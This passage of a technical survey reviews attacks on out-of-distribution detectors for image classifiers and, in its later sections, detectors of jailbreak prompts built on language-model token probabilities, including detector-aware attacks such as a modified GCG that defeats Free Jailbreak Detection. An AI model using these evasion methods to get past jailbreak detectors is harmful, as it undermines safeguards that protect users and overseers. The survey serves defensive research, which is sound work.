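| IKL-AT (2024) | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 93% |
| TRADES-EMFF (2025) | 85.0% | 50.4% | 14.0 | 93% |
| EV-AT (2026) | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 97% |

IKL-AT is harder to fool than AT, but its confidence ranks correct predictions above mistakes less reliably. Sournac and colleagues set out to document this trade-off. TRADES-EMFF, which was designed with uncertainty in mind, does worse than AT on both measures under attack. EV-AT keeps nearly all of IKL-AT's robustness and ranks predictions about as well as AT, so its advantage over AT comes from classifying more inputs correctly.

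The implied AUROCs are all surprisingly high, which may be because of AutoAttack. Pang, Zhang and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. The detector therefore has to separate successful attacks from untouched natural images, which is easier than separating them from failed attacks. Their own network classified 84.3% of accepted images correctly under AutoAttack, whereas a similar one did so for only 58.2% under PGD. Even on the easier AutoAttack task, Sournac and colleagues found that an operator who wanted at most 5% errors among accepted images could accept no more than 26% of the attacked images with any of three strong earlier methods.

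The main EV-AT results also come from attacks, AutoAttack and PGD, that target the label and not the rejection score. CCAT's figures fell when attackers searched for a confident mistake in each wrong class, and EV-AT needs the same test. *Learning to Verify*, a November 2026 paper on training detectors, argues for moving from a single confidence score to systems that compare several aspects of a model's behaviour.

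## Attacks on detectors of out-of-distribution images

The training methods in the previous section mainly protect natural images, but an attacker can also alter an OOD image until the detector accepts it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate the danger with a system that recognises road signs. In what they call an outlier attack, someone slightly alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it. The classifier then has to give the mailbox one of its own labels, perhaps "stop sign". In an inlier attack, someone alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and a car relying on the system may not stop.

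### Why an OOD image gives the attacker more freedom

An attack on an in-distribution image usually has to produce both a wrong label and a normal detection score, and these aims often conflict. If a road sign classifier is given an out-of-distribution image, such as a mailbox, every label it can assign is wrong, so the attacker only has to change the score. The attacker can target whichever class is easiest to reach and switch to another during the attack.

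Chen and colleagues use this freedom in their attack on detectors that read softmax confidence. For an OOD image, PGD lowers the entropy of the output:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy formula contains no target label, so it doesn't matter which class gets the high probability. An output of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.08, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), in any order, has an entropy of 0.11. For a natural image, PGD instead lowers the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the output, which pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K. The attacker doesn't have to choose a wrong label here either, because a rejection withholds the answer whatever the label would have been. But the attacker has to undo the confidence that training built up in one particular class.

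### Large pretrained networks

By 2021, large networks pretrained on huge image collections could separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, a near-OOD task, about as well as people can. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether such detectors withstand an attack. He took a large vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-100 and altered 128 CIFAR-10 images in 30 small FGSM steps. Each attack followed the gradient of the detection score itself, so it targeted the full detector. These are the AUROCs before the attack and with no pixel value changed by more than 1/255:

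| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole, so only its distance from particular classes counts. The detector based on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, compares an image with the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes. It was the easiest to fool. Fort also showed the opposite attack on a photograph of a crab, which is a CIFAR-100 class. A tiny change moved the photograph's Mahalanobis score from about 1,000, typical of natural images, to about 2,800, typical of OOD ones.

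An easier detection task gave no extra protection. With images of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-100, the attack reduced the Mahalanobis detector from 99.4% to 34.5%. Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. Under attack at a slightly lower resolution, the networks reached 56.1% and 54.9% separately, and 68.7% together.

The results depend heavily on the resolution at which the attacker alters the image. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 by 384 before the attack, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to adjust. When he altered 32 of the small originals instead, the Mahalanobis detector's performance fell only from 98.0% to 93.1%. The larger drop at high resolution is probably more relevant to ordinary photographs, which have that many pixels, but it overstates the threat to a system that accepts only small images. Fort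 gave no low-resolution figure for MSP, though other researchers have found that MSP fails on small images too.

### Outlier exposure

The simplest defence shows the classifier some unfamiliar images during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual loss:

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i(x')\right)$$

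Here x is a natural image with label y, and x′ is an outlier, a training image that belongs to none of the classes. The second term is lowest when the network assigns the outlier equal probability for every class. For images, λ was 0.5. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR.

Ten passes of this extra training raised MSP's average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.9% to 92.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The test images came from sources not used in training. A house-number classifier trained with only photographs as outliers also learned to flag emojis. Outliers made by adding noise to images did not improve detection of other outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

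None of this training includes altered outliers. Chen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure and raised its false positive rate by 95.5 percentage points, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

### Training on altered outliers

The next step is adversarial training on the outliers, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proposed in the paper where they proved that ReLU networks become confident far from their training data. Their method, ACET, uses PGD to find the version of each outlier within the budget that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be less confident about it.

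In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compared ACET with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 networks. They altered photographs of house numbers by up to 0.01 per pixel value, about 2.5 brightness levels, to maximise the MSP. The AUROC fell from 97.6% to 3.7% with outlier exposure, but only from 96.6% to 88.0% with ACET. Outlier exposure improved detection of unaltered images but gave no protection against this attack, under which an ordinary network scored 10.6%.

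ACET leaves natural images open to inlier attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore train on both kinds of altered image, in a method they call ALOE:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\delta}\left[-\ln p_y(x+\delta)\right] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\max_{\delta}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i(x'+\delta)\right]$$

ALOE uses the outlier-exposure loss with a PGD attack inside each term. The first attack perturbs a natural image to make the network miss its true label, and the second perturbs an outlier to move the network's output away from uniform. ALOE's five developers reported that it improved AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10. They also proposed ATOM, which selects informative outliers from a large collection and defends only against attacks on OOD inputs.

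All these methods need a good supply of outliers, a weakness that *Out-of-Distribution Data* says they share with ordinary outlier exposure. The paper also says that adding OOD images to adversarial training may make a network generalise less well to natural images.

### A larger budget and an attack on the score

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that earlier tests had used budgets that were too small, such as 1/255 for ALOE, or had attacked the wrong thing. They ran PGD on the detection score itself at 8/255. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over eight sets of OOD images, when the attack alters the natural images, the OOD images or both:

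| Detector | No attack | Natural altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

Altering the OOD images hurt the undefended transformer more than altering the natural ones, as one would expect given the attacker's greater freedom with OOD images. ATOM fell below 50% even against the type of attack it was designed to resist. ALOE stayed above 50% when only one of the two sets was altered, but barely so when that set was the OOD images.

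The paper's conclusion that almost all earlier defences do worse than guessing is based on the last column. That test assumes that someone alters every natural image to look OOD and every OOD image to look natural, which effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Few real attackers control all of a system's inputs, so the two one-sided columns are more realistic. However, the attack on ALOE took only ten steps from one starting point, and a more thorough search might lower ALOE's figures.

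Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on whether an attack targets the classifier or the detector. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers and trains without outliers, had looked robust because its inventors attacked only the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered natural images to fool the classifier, OSAD's accuracy fell to 41.9%, but its detection AUROC was still 81.3%. When they targeted the detector, the accuracy was 77.7% and the AUROC fell to 54.4%.

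ATD, their own proposal, does not use the softmax output. It trains a separate network to tell natural features from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar features come from real outliers and from a generator trained to imitate natural features. During training, PGD attacks both the natural images and the real outliers. Most of the protection seems to come from the underlying classifier, which had itself been adversarially trained. With features from an ordinary classifier, the figure in the last column drops from 69.3% to 2.9%. With the robust features but no adversarial training of the detector, the figure is 51.1%. The attack on ATD ran for 100 steps against the complete detector, but ATD's designers also designed the attack.

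### Certified limits on confidence

An attack can fail on an OOD image even when the detector is vulnerable. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a network's output may be constant around such an image because every neuron in some layer outputs zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even if the allowed perturbation includes an image with high confidence. They used 500 steps, five restarts and images transferred from other networks, and still thought they might have overestimated the robustness of some defences.

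Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), therefore computes a ceiling on the confidence that any attack within the budget could reach. It uses interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network in place of a single value:

1. Give every pixel value the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, find the highest possible input by combining the upper ends of the intervals that have positive weights with the lower ends of those that have negative weights. Reverse the choice to find the lowest.
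3. Apply the ReLU to both ends, and repeat for every layer up to the last hidden one.
4. For each pair of classes k and l, use the final intervals to compute an upper bound u_kl on the logit gap z_k − z_l.
5. Convert these gaps into a ceiling on the MSP:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{MSP}(x+\delta)\;\le\;\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

For example, suppose a neuron has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 with weights of 2 and −1, and the budget allows each input to change by up to 0.1. The neuron's highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the final bounds guarantee that no logit exceeds another by more than 1, then with ten classes the MSP is at most about 0.23. If the largest possible gap is 5, this limit rises to about 0.94, which is too high to be useful to a detector.

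The upper bound is always valid but often far too high, because the method assumes that all neurons can reach their extreme values at once, and the intervals widen from layer to layer. The resulting guarantee is worthless for networks trained without these bounds. GOOD therefore includes the bounds in training and lowers the largest possible logit gap around each outlier.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 images as the OOD set and an attack budget of 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC uses the computed ceiling for each OOD image, so no attack on those images within the budget can lower the AUROC below this value.

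| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Classification accuracy hardly changes, but with the bound on all outliers, the AUROC without an attack is 14 points below that of an ordinary network. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the outlier collection, which still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained to give low confidence to every picture near those outliers also gives low confidence to CIFAR-10's own cats and trucks. Applying the bound only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch restores most of the detection performance without an attack,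 but the guarantee then drops below the level of random guessing.

ACET did better under attack than either version of GOOD, but its 74.5% is not guaranteed, and a stronger attack might lower it. No attack within the allowed budget can lower GOOD's guaranteed figures. GOOD's trade-off is smaller on easier tasks. A house-number classifier trained with GOOD on all outliers had an accuracy of 96.3% and a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 images, at a budget of 0.03. The guarantee covers only OOD images, so it does not prevent an attacker from getting in-distribution images rejected.

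*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a later method, ProoD, and reports guarantees of the same kind with almost no loss in accuracy or in detection of unperturbed out-of-distribution images.

### ROSS: a median over noisy copies

Recent work has returned to detectors that need no retraining. In May 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, presented ROSS, which can strengthen an existing score such as MSP, energy or GEN. It makes 25 noisy copies of the image and computes the score for each. It then takes the median, m, and the median distance of the scores from m, called σ. Higher scores mean more natural here, and the final score is

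$$S = \min(\tau, m) + \max(0,\, m-\tau)\left(1+\frac{0.05}{\sigma}\right)$$

where τ is the level that 95% of natural images exceed. The score rewards stability, but only above τ. Suppose τ is 0.6. An image with a median of 0.9 gets 1.2 if σ is 0.05, and 2.4 if σ is 0.01. An image with a median of 0.5 gets 0.5 however stable it is, because some very unfamiliar images produce low scores that barely move.

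Stoica and colleagues tested attacks in both directions. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks, with the figure for altered natural images first and altered OOD images second:

| Detector | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7% / 25.1% | 27.9% / 3.8% |
| GEN | 52.4% / 24.1% | 26.0% / 3.5% |
| PRO with GEN | 71.9% / 41.3% | 56.0% / 10.5% |
| ROSS with MSP | 69.7% / 70.0% | 52.3% / 52.7% |
| ROSS with GEN | 72.0% / 71.6% | 56.9% / 54.3% |

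PRO, a detector from 2025, searches around each image for the lowest score it can find. This protects it somewhat when an attacker lowers the scores of natural images, but much less when an attacker raises the scores of OOD images. ROSS does about equally well against both attacks. At 8/255, however, it is only slightly better than guessing, and on CIFAR-100 networks it is below 45%.

The noise also weakens detection when there is no attack. With GEN as the base score, the AUROC on unaltered images fell from 91.2% at the lowest noise level tested to 84.7% at the level ROSS uses. This 6.5-point drop is larger than many of the differences between rival detectors, though Stoica and colleagues call it minimal.

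The attacks in the table followed only the gradient of the base score, without accounting for the noisy copies, the median or the reward for stability. The figures therefore measure only how ROSS handles images made to fool a different detector. An appendix briefly describes an attack on ROSS itself at 4/255, which averaged over five noisy copies. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. Stoica and colleagues take this as a sign that the base score already gives the attacker the most precise gradient.

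Another explanation is that the search was poor. Someone who knows the detector can always reuse the images from the ordinary attack, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as well. Five copies also give only a rough estimate of a median over 25. ROSS computes its score without gradients, but an attacker can still differentiate the base score on each noisy copy. Roth and colleagues' noise test also resisted its inventors' own noise-averaged attack fairly well, until other teams found a better objective. Nobody has yet shown whether ROSS would resist an attack with a better objective, such as raising the median over many copies while also reducing the spread.

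### TriScore: three signals and two kinds of attack

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, October 2026) combines three signals from one classifier, so an image that looks normal on one may still stand out on another. The first is energy, computed after subtracting each class's average logit. The second estimates how far the features before the final layer would have to move to erase the top class's lead. The third compares the softmax outputs for the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped version. TriScore standardises each signal on natural images and gives the most weight to whichever looks most unusual.

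The main tests use ten attacks that target only the classifier, not the detector, mostly with a perturbation size of 4/255. The altered images are ImageNet photographs that belong to the classifier's own classes, so they are adversarial examples rather than OOD images in the usual sense. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on each of the four networks tested, with averages from 62.1% to 72.0%, compared with 58.4% to 61.4% for MSP. However, at a false alarm rate of 5%, TriScore detected only 6% to 13% of the altered images. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the other detectors had a higher average than TriScore.

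An appendix then attacks the complete detector. The attacker takes 40 PGD steps at 4/255 and combines two gradients, one that makes the classifier wrong and one, with weight λ, that lowers the TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard first scale both gradients to the same length. The table shows the share of 2,000 images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed, at a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
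|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% |

At the best value of the weight λ for each network, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows about it. A researcher who tried only λ = 2 might have reported that the detector was robust, because at that value the attack failed on at least 69% of images for every network.

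An attack using one gradient through the combined score succeeded, although the argument for combining the three signals was that an attacker would find it hard to satisfy them all at once. It succeeded even though it treated part of the second signal as a constant to simplify the computation. Gursoy and Mansard did not try the same attack on OOD images. There the attacker would not need a wrong label, and so would not need the first gradient or have to choose λ.

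## First-token probabilities as a detector of jailbreak prompts

Language models also end in a softmax, which they apply once for every token they write. A token is a word or part of a word, and the classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. A chatbot therefore produces the same kind of probabilities as an image classifier, including a top probability, at every position in its reply.

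The abnormal input is a jailbreak prompt, a request worded to make a model comply when it was trained to refuse. Attackers have no perturbation budget because they can write anything. Two kinds of detector use token probabilities. Perplexity filters measure how predictable the prompt's wording is, while other detectors score the start of the reply, where the model begins to comply or refuse.

### Perplexity filters

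A language model gives every token of a prompt a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The filter flags prompts with high perplexity. Any language model can compute the score, so the filter does not need access to the model it protects.

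The filter works well on prompts that contain gibberish and poorly on most others. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured its AUROC against several attacks on two open chat models:

| Jailbreak prompts | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (partly unreadable) | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| AutoDAN (readable) | 0.817 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten, two groups | 0.533 and 0.685 | 0.530 and 0.683 |
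| Cipher (fixed format) | 0.007 | 0.027 |

Cipher prompts follow a set pattern, which makes them more predictable than ordinary questions, so the filter ranks almost all of them as more normal than benign prompts.

A whole-prompt average can also hide a short strange passage. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) chose benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of fluent attacks, so that perplexity would not distinguish the two. On six models, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. Scoring only the least predictable stretch of each prompt raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.91.

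Their own detector looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt. At each token it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and standardises it, using the operator's fixed opening instructions as the baseline. It then keeps a running total of the standardised values Z:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

For example, values of 0.5, −1, 2, 1.5 and 1 give running totals of 0.5, 0, 2, 3.5 and 4.5. The total soon falls after a brief spike but keeps growing during a sustained rise until it crosses the threshold. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91. Using a running total matters more than using entropy. On Llama 2 7B, the same procedure scored 0.918 with negative log-probabilities and 0.878 with entropy.

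### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen and colleagues' own method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), applies the maximum softmax probability to the first token of the reply:

1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.
2. Run the model and divide the logits for the first reply token by a temperature, which can change how prompts rank.
3. Apply the softmax and take the largest probability.
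4. Flag the prompt if this probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, let the model continue its reply.

The model has to compute these logits anyway, so the detector adds almost no computation. In one test on Llama 2, replies took 394 seconds in total without FJD and 396 with it. However, the instruction stays in place for the real reply, so it can change the answers that ordinary users receive. The method also involves some training, because Chen and colleagues chose the temperature using a training set.

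They offer several reasons why a jailbreak prompt might lower confidence. The most concrete is a conflict between complying and refusing. A prompt that only partly overcomes the model's training may leave both kinds of opening likely. A plainly harmful request usually produces no such conflict. According to *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B gives the first token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, because its refusals tend to begin that way. FJD would therefore accept a plainly harmful request, which does little damage if the model then refuses it.

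These are the results for AutoDAN prompts. The second column uses the first token's confidence with temperature scaling but without the instruction, and the last two give FJD's detection and false alarm rates at one threshold per model:

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, FJD | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 93.3% | 12.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 95.8% | 9.7% |
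| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 95.4% | 12.1% |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 81.7% | 19.2% |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 86.8% | 44.1% |

Even where its AUROC is highest, the detector raises many false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 1% of its alarms on Llama 2 7B would be correct.

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. On Vicuna 7B, the AUROC is 0.162 with neither step, 0.171 with temperature scaling alone, 0.786 with the instruction alone and 0.796 with both. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of the input influenced the first token, and found that the instruction had more influence when the prompt was benign. They conclude that the instruction raises the model's confidence on benign prompts, while a jailbreak prompt draws the model's attention away from the instruction.

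The wording of the instruction also matters. On Llama 2 7B, four alternative wordings gave AUROCs of 0.916 to 0.962 for AutoDAN prompts, all better than no instruction. For Cipher prompts, three of the four did worse than no instruction.

Instead of writing the instruction in words, a defender can learn it as a list of numbers fed to the model. Training pushes the first-token probabilities towards certainty on benign prompts and a uniform distribution on jailbreaks, much as outlier exposure does for images. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUROC for AutoDAN from 0.796 to 0.997. The training examples included AutoDAN prompts but no Cipher prompts, so the rise from 0.863 to 0.931 on Cipher is better evidence that the method generalises.

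### When a jailbreak makes the model more confident

The AUROC of 0.047 on Vicuna 13B means that the model was almost always more confident about its first token after an AutoDAN prompt than after a benign one. PGD reverses the ranking of images in the same way. An automated jailbreak attack is optimized to make a compliant reply likely, and if it succeeds completely, the model's confidence in the first token of that reply is high. The reply to a benign question may have many reasonable openings, which would spread the probability over more tokens.

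Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because its direction depends on the attack as well as the model. These are AUROCs for Vicuna 13B:

| Jailbreak prompts | Perplexity | First token, no instruction | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.789 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Cipher | 0.026 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| GCG | 0.985 | 0.520 | 0.783 |
| AdvPrompter (readable) | 0.593 | 0.902 | 0.722 |

A reversed first-token score would detect AutoDAN but miss AdvPrompter. FJD's main achievement here is that its score keeps the same direction for all four attacks, but its instruction makes AdvPrompter prompts harder to detect. Perplexity is far better than FJD on GCG but useless on Cipher, so combining the two detectors might work well against attackers who target neither of them.

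### Single Pass Detection

A detector can learn a direction from examples instead of having one chosen in advance. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) look at the first five tokens of the reply. At each position they take the 50 most likely tokens and compute the negative logarithm of each probability, so that 0.9 becomes 0.11 and 0.001 becomes 6.91. The resulting 250 numbers describe the shape of the distribution as well as its peak.

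These numbers go to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of training examples with as wide a gap as possible. The SVM used here can draw a curved boundary. The system can hold back the first tokens until the SVM has classified the prompt, so a flagged prompt gets no answer.

Every jailbreak prompt in the test had already succeeded against the model in question. For the closed GPT models, only the five most likely tokens were visible, so the detector used 25 positions instead of five:

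| Model | Tokens per position | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 50 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 5 | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 91.2% | 13.3% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from only 40 jailbreak prompts, of which the detector caught 34. With so few prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The detector caught all 25 AutoDAN prompts but only nine of the 15 GCG prompts.

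The detector learns the marks of particular attacks more than those of jailbreaking in general. Candogan and colleagues trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on others, using Vicuna. PAIR and PAP are two further attacks whose prompts read like ordinary requests:

| Trained on | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught | PAP caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 36.0% |
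| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 34.0% | 13.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Candogan and colleagues argue that this is a minor weakness, since retraining an SVM takes seconds and needs few examples. On Llama 2, one example of each attack was enough to catch 96.6%. But someone must first notice the new attack, and until then the detector may catch none of it.

The detector can also wrongly flag unfamiliar benign prompts. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of a set of programming prompts, but adding 200 such prompts to the training data cut this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, it flagged only 0.2% even without the added prompts. In another test on Vicuna, asking for replies that began with a set phrase reduced false alarms on benign questions from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the wording of a harmless request can change its score considerably.

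### Attacks aimed at the detectors

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on Vicuna 7B against a modified form of GCG that took the detector into account. The AUROC was 0.476, slightly worse than guessing, down from 0.725 for ordinary GCG on the same model. This comparison is fairer than one with AutoDAN, for which the AUROC was 0.796. The AUROC doesn't show how many of the modified attack's prompts also obtained a harmful answer.

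FJD also detected prompts that the attacker had prepared on a different model. On Vicuna 7B, its AUROC was 0.902 for prompts from Llama 2 and 0.889 for those from Guanaco. Such transferred prompts may be the more common threat, because someone who runs their own copy of a model can switch the detector off, and someone attacking a hosted service often has no access to its weights. But some services run open-weight models, so their attackers can prepare prompts on an exact copy. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret, which goes against Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works.

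In a different test on Llama 2, Candogan and colleagues added a penalty to the GCG attack for producing token probabilities far from the average for benign prompts, measured by KL divergence. The ordinary attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps, but the penalised one never succeeded within 500. They suspect that a harmful reply with natural-looking probabilities may be very hard or impossible to obtain.

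Their own measurements weaken that conclusion. Individual benign prompts diverged from the average by 0.03 to 0.62, and ordinary attacks already fell within that range, at about 0.2 to 0.5. The penalty therefore made the attack harder without targeting whatever the SVM uses to tell attacks from benign prompts.

### Limited access to the probabilities

A company that runs a model can read all its logits, but a customer who builds a product on it may not be able to. Candogan and colleagues could work with five tokens per position, with some loss of accuracy on Vicuna. FJD uses a single probability, but rescaling it by temperature requires the rest of the distribution. If the top five tokens have 90% of the probability, the result depends on whether the other 10% belongs to one token or is spread over thousands. This may matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues used the probabilities that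 OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-3.5, and FJD scored between 0.943 and 0.955 on prompts transferred from open models.

Some services return only text, so their customers cannot use either method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest estimating uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly, but that would take more computation, and the main advantage of these detectors is that they need little.

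### Newer models and newer signals

The main tests of both detectors used models from 2023, and neither seems to have a published test on the leading models of 2026. The old results may not hold for newer models, since the direction of the signal varied even among the older ones. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before answering, so their first token may have little to do with whether they comply.

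In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the final softmax step to the hidden layers of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, and tracked how entropy changed over each prompt. The trend separated harmful from benign prompts best in the middle layers and less well in the last one. Entropy tended to fall during harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen but rise on Gemma, so a defender would again have to learn the direction for each model.

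The last token of a prompt may also be a poor place to look for signs of a jailbreak. *Before the Last Token* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's hidden state whether a prompt is harmful. On OLMo 3 7B, for jailbreaks that the probe missed at the last token, its score there averaged 0.12, but its highest score within the harmful request averaged 0.95. This comparison covers only the 39% of missed prompts that contained the original request word for word. The model computes its first-token probabilities from the last position, so evidence of the request may have weakened by then. But taking the highest probe score over many positions would probably raise more false alarms.

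Another approach keeps the first token but asks the model a better question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 100, give it graded examples, and read the first-token logits of the 101 possible numbers. A softmax over these logits gives an average grade, s⁺. A second prompt asks how benign the request is and gives s⁻. The final score is

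$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - s^{-})$$

and the system blocks requests that score above 50. Grades of 80 for malice and 30 for benignness, for example, give a score of 75. On Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of jailbreak prompts from six attacks, with 1.9% false alarms. A perplexity filter let through 93.7%. Without the graded examples, SelfGrader let through 70.3%, so the probabilities are informative only when the prompt makes clear what the numbers mean.

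SelfGrader also blocked every prompt from a random search designed to make a guard model choose a permissive answer. An attack that follows the gradient of the combined score would be a harder test.

False alarms on real traffic may be a bigger obstacle than any one attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal signals, though not FJD or Single Pass Detection. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which compares a prompt's path through the layers with those of known examples, flagged 11.6% of benign user prompts on Llama 3 and 23.6% to 27.2% on the three other models. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but some detectors with a high AUROC then missed most prompts from particular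 attacks.

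## Whether detection can be easier than robust classification

Most of the detectors described so far failed when attacked directly, although detecting an attacked image seems easier than classifying it because it doesn't require finding the right label. Carlini and Wagner showed early on how general the problem was by evading ten detectors that worked in quite different ways. Tramèr later proved that a robust detector can be converted, given enough computing power, into a classifier that is robust at half the perturbation budget.

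### Ten detectors and three attackers

The ten detectors came from the first seven papers on the subject. Three used extra network layers or an extra class to recognise attacked images. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two compared the statistics of natural and adversarial images, one used blurring, and one used dropout. Only the dropout detector uses the softmax output, so the survey is relevant to softmax detection mainly for its method.

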